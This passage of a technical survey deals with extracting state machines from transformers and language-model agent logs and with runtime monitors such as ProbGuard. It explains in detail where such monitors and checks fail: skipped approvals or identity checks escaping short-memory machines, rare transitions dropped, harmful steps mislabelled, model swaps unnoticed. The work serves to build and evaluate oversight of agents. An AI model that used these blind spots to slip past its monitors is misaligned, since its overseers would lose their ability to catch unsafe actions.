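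Many trees spell out badly nested words. On one transformer, a learner that skipped these words finished after 136 queries with a 2-state automaton for the exact grammar of balanced brackets. A separate check ran the network on 78 of the skipped words, and it accepted 33. When da Silva and Yovine let the learner use the network's answers on badly nested words, the automaton grew to 53 states. The learner tried 12,001 such words and the network accepted 9,535, about half with too many opening brackets and half with too many closing ones. In a control experiment on 15 languages that contain only well-nested words, none of the 24,228 trials of badly nested words led to acceptance.

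The share of accepted words isn't an error rate, because the learner chose the words and kept exploring where it had found faults. The PAC guarantee is also loose. Each query of the transformer was slow, so da Silva and Yovine set both of its parameters to 0.05 and limited the trees to depth five. With those settings, the first equivalence query needs only 74 trees. Each accepted word is still a real mistake by the network. The grammar extracted at the end omits all these mistakes because it can describe only well-nested words, so a model checker should search the tree automaton instead.

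### Accurate predictions with inconsistent states

The networks in these experiments were small. For larger transformers, one can test whether a compact state machine is likely to exist before trying to extract it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

They start from a weakness in the usual test, which checks whether the model's next symbol is legal. In their version of Connect Four, two players fill seven columns of 1,000 places each until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, without looking at the game so far, makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards. Different states often allow the same next move and can be told apart only by a longer continuation, just as separating U0 from U1 in the payment policy takes three requests.

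Their tests compare longer continuations. They need the true machine of the domain:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state. The model passes if it allows the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. It compares the shortest continuations that really separate those states with the ones that separate them according to the model. Recall is the share of the real ones that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's that are real.

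A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on shortest routes and another, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 91 million random walks.

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
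| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides when 75% of turns are random detours | 0% | 74% |

Both models almost always choose legal turns (the 100% is rounded), but even the better one treats two routes to the same place differently half the time. The model therefore has more classes of histories than the city has states. An exact machine for the model would be larger than the true machine, which already needs about 21 million states, one for each combination of current intersection and destination.

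The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and one trained on synthetic games did well, although the older tests had rated the two about equally. Training on narrow, expert data seems to produce less consistent models, which is a problem for extracting machines from policies trained on expert demonstrations. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, where the best score of any model was 0.53. All eight models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

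### Training for consistent states

Several groups have since tried to train transformers that score better. Teoh and colleagues add a second objective, in which a small network must predict the transformer's next last-layer vector from its current one and the next symbol. They prove that if a transformer meets both objectives perfectly, its current vector contains everything needed to predict the future, as a recurrent network's state does. On the taxi data, ordinary training for six passes instead of one gave a compression score of 0.65. Adding the new objective raised the score to 0.71 and the share of valid rides under random detours from 85% to 95%.

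Predicting several symbols ahead has given mixed results. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it improves compression on this benchmark, but in Teoh and colleagues' experiments the score fell from 0.65 to 0.64.

Vafa and other colleagues followed up with a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). The test fits a trained model to many small artificial data sets and checks whether the functions it learns respect the states of the supposed world. This measures what the model tends to assume when it learns something new, so it bears less directly on extraction.

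### A faithful map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion that the taxi model has an incoherent map. In the model trained on random walks, they could read the current intersection from one middle layer's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn from there. In 89% of cases, a linear readout of the activations also predicted which intersection a given turn leads to.

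They attribute the model's failures to losing track of the taxi's position. The model represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small space, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test in which the model drives between randomly chosen places.

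Their explanation also covers the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations showed the right intersection at the end of both routes. Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, because longer continuations gave the model more chances to lose track of its position. Strengthening the position signal throughout raised the ordinary score from 0.52 to 0.69.

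This explains the inconsistency but doesn't remove it. An exact machine has to match the taxi model on every continuation, so it has to reproduce the model's navigation errors. Black-box tests can find these errors if the test routes are long enough. A machine built from the activations in that middle layer could miss them, because it would look much like the real street map, which allows no illegal turns. The transformer took an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides between random places.

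## State machines from the traces of language-model agents

Most of the transformers in these extraction experiments were small and only predicted symbols. A language-model agent runs a much larger transformer in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a message or calls a tool. The program around it, the harness, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. Researchers have begun to build state machines of these agents, mostly from logs of past runs.

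### Why hardly anyone queries an agent

L* chooses its own words, resets the system after each one and assumes every answer is correct, all of which is difficult with agents. Their inputs are free text, so the symbol "approval" has to be sent as an actual approval message, and the agent may accept one wording but not another. Many words cannot be sent, because a tool result can arrive only after the agent has called that tool. The same input can produce different outputs, since the model usually samples its text. The agent also rereads its whole context at every step, so a remark in the first message can change what it does fifty steps later.

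Runs also cost time and money. On the recurrent networks of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, property-directed verification needed 28,318 queries on average, and extracting the whole machine first needed 3.7 million. Suppose that one agent run takes a minute and costs $0.10:

| | Runs | Time in sequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-directed verification | 28,318 | 20 days | $2,800 |
| Extracting the whole machine first | 3.7 million | 7 years | $370,000 |
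| Property-directed, each query run 300 times | 8.5 million | 16 years | $850,000 |

Running a hundred sandboxes in parallel would cut the 20 days to under five hours at the same price, and $2,800 is not much for a company about to let an agent move money. But the last row is closer to the actual cost for a random agent, because it takes about 300 runs to be 95% sure of seeing an action that the agent takes 1% of the time. Even that estimate is optimistic, because those networks read only five letters and the number of L* queries grows in proportion to the size of the alphabet.

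The recent studies of full agents learn from recorded runs instead. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, leave active learning to future work.

### One state per activity

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest construction. It first turns every message in a log into an activity symbol. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise it is an action tag or a command or, if the message has neither, the sender's role and the type of content, such as "text from the user". This gives alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols.

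They then arrange the runs in a prefix tree, as RPNI and Alergia do, but merge all nodes reached by the same activity into one state, without comparing what happens next. In the run *user, search, edit, search, execute*, the two *search* nodes merge, which creates a loop between searching and editing. The finished machine has one state per activity plus a start state. Finally, they drop every transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

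Cho and colleagues tried this on twelve public datasets, including logs of coding, web browsing and customer service. The machines had 7 to 43 states and took at most 110 milliseconds to build. To test how well they generalise, the team measured replay fitness, the share of a run's symbols that the machine can follow, on runs not used to build the machines. It was at least 0.997. The machines also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs on the datasets tested, which shows that they don't accept everything.

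Some of these results are less impressive than they look. The number of states equals the size of the alphabet plus one by construction, so it doesn't measure how complicated the agent is, and it is unsurprising that it stayed the same across five random splits of the data. The paper reports that RPNI produced up to 63,897 states on the same logs, but RPNI should merge everything when it has no negative examples. The version tested mostly hit a two-minute time limit and returned something close to the raw prefix tree. Alergia is a fairer comparison, and it fitted the logs about as well as the paper's method with 1.0 to 6.0 times as many states.

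The logs contain only positive examples, so Gold's theorem applies. Cho and colleagues state that they recover which activities followed which in the logs rather than the process that generated the logs.

### A memory of one step

A bigram model predicts the next symbol from the current one alone. On all twelve datasets, the machine's predictions matched a bigram model's to within 0.0009 bits per step. The construction guarantees this match because the machine's state is just the last activity.

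The payment policy shows how this affects a safety check. Suppose its log records four activities: an invoice, an approval, a refused request and a paid request. The resulting machine has five states. If the three input symbols arrive equally often, the machine gives a request that directly follows a refusal a 1 in 13 chance of success, no matter how many refusals came before. But the policy never pays after one or two refusals and always pays after three. A model checker returns two requests in a row as the shortest violation. The policy refuses both on replay, so an analyst who stopped there would dismiss a real fault as a false alarm.

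The machine's short memory produces false alarms for rules about the order of actions. In the customer-service logs, every tool's answer gets the same symbol, so the machine's state after an answer doesn't record which tool the agent just used. For example, a rule might forbid a refund before an identity check. If the agent ever issues a refund right after a tool's answer, the machine will almost certainly contain a path that reaches the refund through some other tool and skips the check, even if the agent always does the check.

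Cho and colleagues' own tests reveal a related weakness in detecting missing steps, which would include a skipped approval. They altered real runs by one symbol and checked whether the machine rejected them. It rejected 90% to 100% of the runs with an extra step, but when a step was missing, it rejected only 80% in the retail logs, 77% in the airline logs and 61% in the telecom logs.

The analyst can make the machine track whether identity was checked by first running the property automaton over the logs and attaching its state to every symbol. "Tool answer, identity checked" and "tool answer, identity not checked" then become separate states, and the false alarms about refunds disappear. But the machine can then reach a bad state only through a step that some recorded run took, so the check fails exactly when the logs already contain a violation. The analyst could have found that violation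 by scanning the logs, without building a machine.

### Letting the data choose the states

Alergia can assign two histories to different states even if they end with the same activity, provided that they continue differently. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that tests the security of deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model supplies the abstraction map by proposing categories for the agent's actions and for the responses, merging categories that mean the same thing, and labelling each step with an action category and a response category. Alergia then learns a Markov chain from 20 labelled runs per task.

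One of these chains shows a habit that is hard to spot in raw logs. After finding the weakness it needed, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. This finding serves the paper's aim of understanding the agent.

For a safety check, 20 runs are very few. With α = 0.05 and 20 visits to each of two nodes, the Hoeffding test separates the nodes only if their frequencies differ by more than about 61 percentage points, so it will distinguish hardly any histories. Most of the chain's structure therefore comes from the labels. If the labelling model puts a harmful step in a harmless category, the chain won't record the step as harmful, and model checking can't detect it.

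### Fitting the machine and succeeding at the task

Cho and colleagues found that replay fitness, a measure of how well a run fits the machine, does not predict failure on its own. They tested it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. The machine was learned from both failed and successful runs, so it can follow both.

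They got much better results by using the machine to organise other information. For each state, they recorded how often a run visited it, how long the messages were and how often errors occurred. They also measured how surprising the run's transitions were. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.94 on nine datasets. On the only one with safety labels, its AUROC was 0.89.

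The state machine added little on logs from the coding agent SWE-agent, where a simpler classifier scored 0.813 with the per-state features and 0.793 with features of the plain activity sequence. The team also simulated a monitor that stops coding runs early. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% had failed, only slightly above the 84.3% failure rate for all runs.

### One machine for four language models

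The customer-service logs come from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing the same tasks. A single state machine replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that the structure of the behaviour depends more on the harness than on the language model.

That machine was learned from the pooled logs of all four models, so its near-perfect fit is unsurprising. Machines learned from one model's logs and tested on another's provide better evidence, and they still support the conclusion, with an average fitness of 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. Whichever model is running, a user's message tends to come before a reply and a tool's answer comes after a call. The prompt and the available tools determine much of the rest.

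A machine that looks nearly the same for four different policies mostly describes what they have in common, which makes it less useful for checking any one of them. Two models could differ in the behaviour that matters, such as whether they issue a refund when a customer insists, and still produce machines with the same transitions. The difference would show up only in the probabilities, or in the few percent of one model's steps that the other model's machine can't replay.

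### Transitions that occur once

Dropping transitions that occur only once makes sense for prediction, because they are mostly noise and removing them barely lowers fitness, but it makes much less sense for a safety check. Suppose the payment log contains just one run in which the policy pays after three refusals. The transition from a refusal to a payment then occurs only once, so the construction drops it and the remaining machine passes the check. An analyst checking safety should therefore keep the transitions that occur only once. Cho and colleagues prove that the machine can then replay every recorded run in full.

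A transition that never occurred in the logs is missing either way. If each of r transitions appears in a run with probability at least p, the logs contain all of them with probability 1 − δ after

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

independent runs. For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. For transitions that appear in one run in 10,000, it gives about 69,000, and the dataset has 2,000.

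### ProbGuard's Markov chain over safety predicates

ProbGuard monitors an agent while it runs and estimates how likely it is to stay safe. Each state is a combination of answers to yes/no predicates that experts define. For a household robot that must not leave the stove unattended, the predicates might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least ten minutes". The experts also rule out combinations and transitions that make no sense. An important fact, such as the stove being on, stays in the state for as long as it is true, even if it became true long ago. A state that recorded only the name of the last activity could lose that fact.

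ProbGuard then estimates a Markov chain from recorded runs. If the runs went from state i to state j a total of n_ij times, left state i a total of n_i times, and the experts allow k_i transitions out of it, the estimate for each allowed transition is

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

Laplace smoothing adds one to every count, so allowed but unobserved transitions get a small probability instead of zero. This is the cautious choice for safety, but the size of that probability depends on the amount of data, not on the agent. After 30 visits to a state with eight allowed transitions, an unsafe transition that never happened gets a probability of 1/38, or 2.6%. If a run passes through such a state 50 times, smoothing alone produces a predicted risk of 74%.

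While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up its current state and asks the model checker PRISM for

P=? [ G ¬unsafe ],

the probability that no unsafe state ever occurs from here on. If the answer is below a threshold θ, it intervenes, either by halting the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt. In one example, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the prompt gets a warning that names the rule and the risky transition.

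Traffic rules with deadlines, such as "move off within ten seconds of a green light", need extra memory. Wang and colleagues use a separate automaton to count down the remaining time, and check the product of this automaton and the Markov chain. At ten steps a second, the automaton has 103 states.

### How well the warnings worked

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, learning a chain for each task from 30 runs:

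| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halting, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halting, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion, clearly better than halting at θ = 0.5 on both measures. With warnings, the rates of unsafe runs and completed runs add up to only 62%, so at least 38% of runs were neither unsafe nor complete. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a current one might have a very different baseline rate of unsafe behaviour.

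The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system built from neural networks and hand-written rules, with no language model in it. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives. It warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead in the best of seven scenarios, but less than a second ahead in three others. Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but at θ = 0.7 ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so a warning at that setting doesn't help distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

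Expert predicates seem to matter a lot. When Cho and colleagues ran their own version of ProbGuard on general agent logs, with activity names in place of predicates, its AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.53 and 0.72. This comparison puts ProbGuard at a disadvantage, because the team had to run it without the predicates that carry its safety knowledge, but most agents don't come with expert predicates.

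The evidence for such monitors is limited overall. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce agent safety, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They give the lowest certainty grade to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies.

### What the PAC analysis requires

Wang and colleagues also calculate how many runs would be needed for a PAC guarantee, meaning that, with confidence 1 − δ, the chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability. Small errors in transition probabilities can add up over a run, and a conditioning number B bounds their combined effect. If every transition probability is within ε/B of its true value, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of its true value. The number of visits required to each state therefore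 grows roughly with B².

For the household chains, B was between 1 and 481. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs per task. For the driving chains, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. Wang and colleagues therefore drop the smoothing for the driving chains and guarantee only the single property they check, which takes 185 to 1,016 runs.

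They learned all their chains from 30 runs, so none of the tested monitors has either guarantee. They acknowledge this, and the tests suggest that a chain can give useful warnings without one. But even with enough runs, a tolerance of 0.1 would be too loose to distinguish an agent that is always safe from one that breaks the rule in 5% of runs. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's next state depends only on its current abstract state. If the predicates leave out something the agent remembers, the model may be wrong, and more runs will make its estimate more precise without correcting it.

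### Testing the Markov assumption

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) proposes testing this assumption before relying on the chain. Its procedure clusters the steps of recorded runs into states, estimates a Markov chain that ends in success or failure, and applies two tests.

The order test asks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is already known. It compares the ordinary first-order chain with a second-order chain, which uses the last two states, by the Akaike information criterion. This measure rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for every parameter:

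ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the data under the fitted chain, k is the number of free parameters, and the subscripts are the orders of the chains. The first-order chain passes if ΔAIC is positive. With five states and two possible endings, the first-order chain has 30 free parameters and the second-order chain has 150, so AIC prefers the second-order chain only if it raises ℓ by more than 120.

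The goodness-of-fit test compares the number of steps to success that the chain predicts with the number in the logs. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The analyst should use the chain only if it passes both tests.

On 30 sets of artificial runs from a first-order chain, both tests passed every time. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, the goodness-of-fit test still passed every time, while the order test rejected all 15. A chain can evidently get the length of runs right but the order of events wrong. The goodness-of-fit test also excludes unsuccessful runs, and with 100 successful ones it still passes when there is a gap of about 14 percentage points.

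All the runs in these experiments were artificial. In the main experiment, the procedure learned from half of the runs of seven simulated agent frameworks and predicted the share of successes by each step in the other half to within 0.053. Because Markov chains generated those runs, the result shows only that the procedure can recover a chain when there is one. The paper states that it doesn't prove that real agent logs are Markov, and it leaves tests on real benchmark logs to future work.

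Cho and colleagues provide some evidence from real logs. They measured the remaining uncertainty about the next activity, in bits, given the activities just before it:

| Logs | No context | Last activity | Last two | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (browsing) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

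The last activity explains most of what is predictable, as Cho and colleagues stress. For SWE-agent, though, the one before it removes another quarter of the remaining uncertainty. Over roughly 111,000 steps, that raises ℓ by about 20,000, while a second-order chain over 24 activities has about 12,700 extra parameters. The first-order chain would fail the order test. (Extra context can't really increase uncertainty, so the rise from 0.74 to 0.79 for Mind2Web must be an artefact of the estimates.)

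Passing the test wouldn't show that a first-order chain is adequate for a safety check either. In the payment traffic where a tenth of the messages are requests, the test would nearly always select a first-order chain for a log of 10,000 events, although the policy's fault depends on three refusals in a row. The test measures whether extra memory improves predictions enough on average to justify the added parameters, and an unsafe action that follows one rare history hardly affects that average.

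### What a passed check covers

Suppose a Markov chain learned from an agent's logs passes a check that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 50 steps is at most 1%. This result describes the agent's recorded behaviour with a particular model, prompt and set of tools. If the Markov assumption holds, the observed frequencies of transitions between the chosen states imply a risk of at most 1%. Errors in those frequencies accumulate over the 50 steps, so the 1% bound needs a margin of error.

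The result holds only for the model, prompt and tools that produced the logs. Replay fitness falls when the tools change. It dropped to between 0.00 and 0.51 when Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one dataset on the machine extracted from another. But it averaged 0.96 or higher when one language model was exchanged for another, so an operator monitoring replay fitness could easily miss a change of model, which matters most for safety. ProbGuard's warnings also change the prompt. Its chains come from runs without warnings, so after the first warning they no longer describe quite the same agent.

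A violation found in such a chain is easier to use than a pass, because the analyst can try to reproduce it in a sandbox. At $0.10 a run, 300 attempts cost $30 and would very likely expose a fault that occurs in at least 1% of attempts. The logs thus provide a cheap first hypothesis, and the analyst pays for queries only where the chain predicts a violation.
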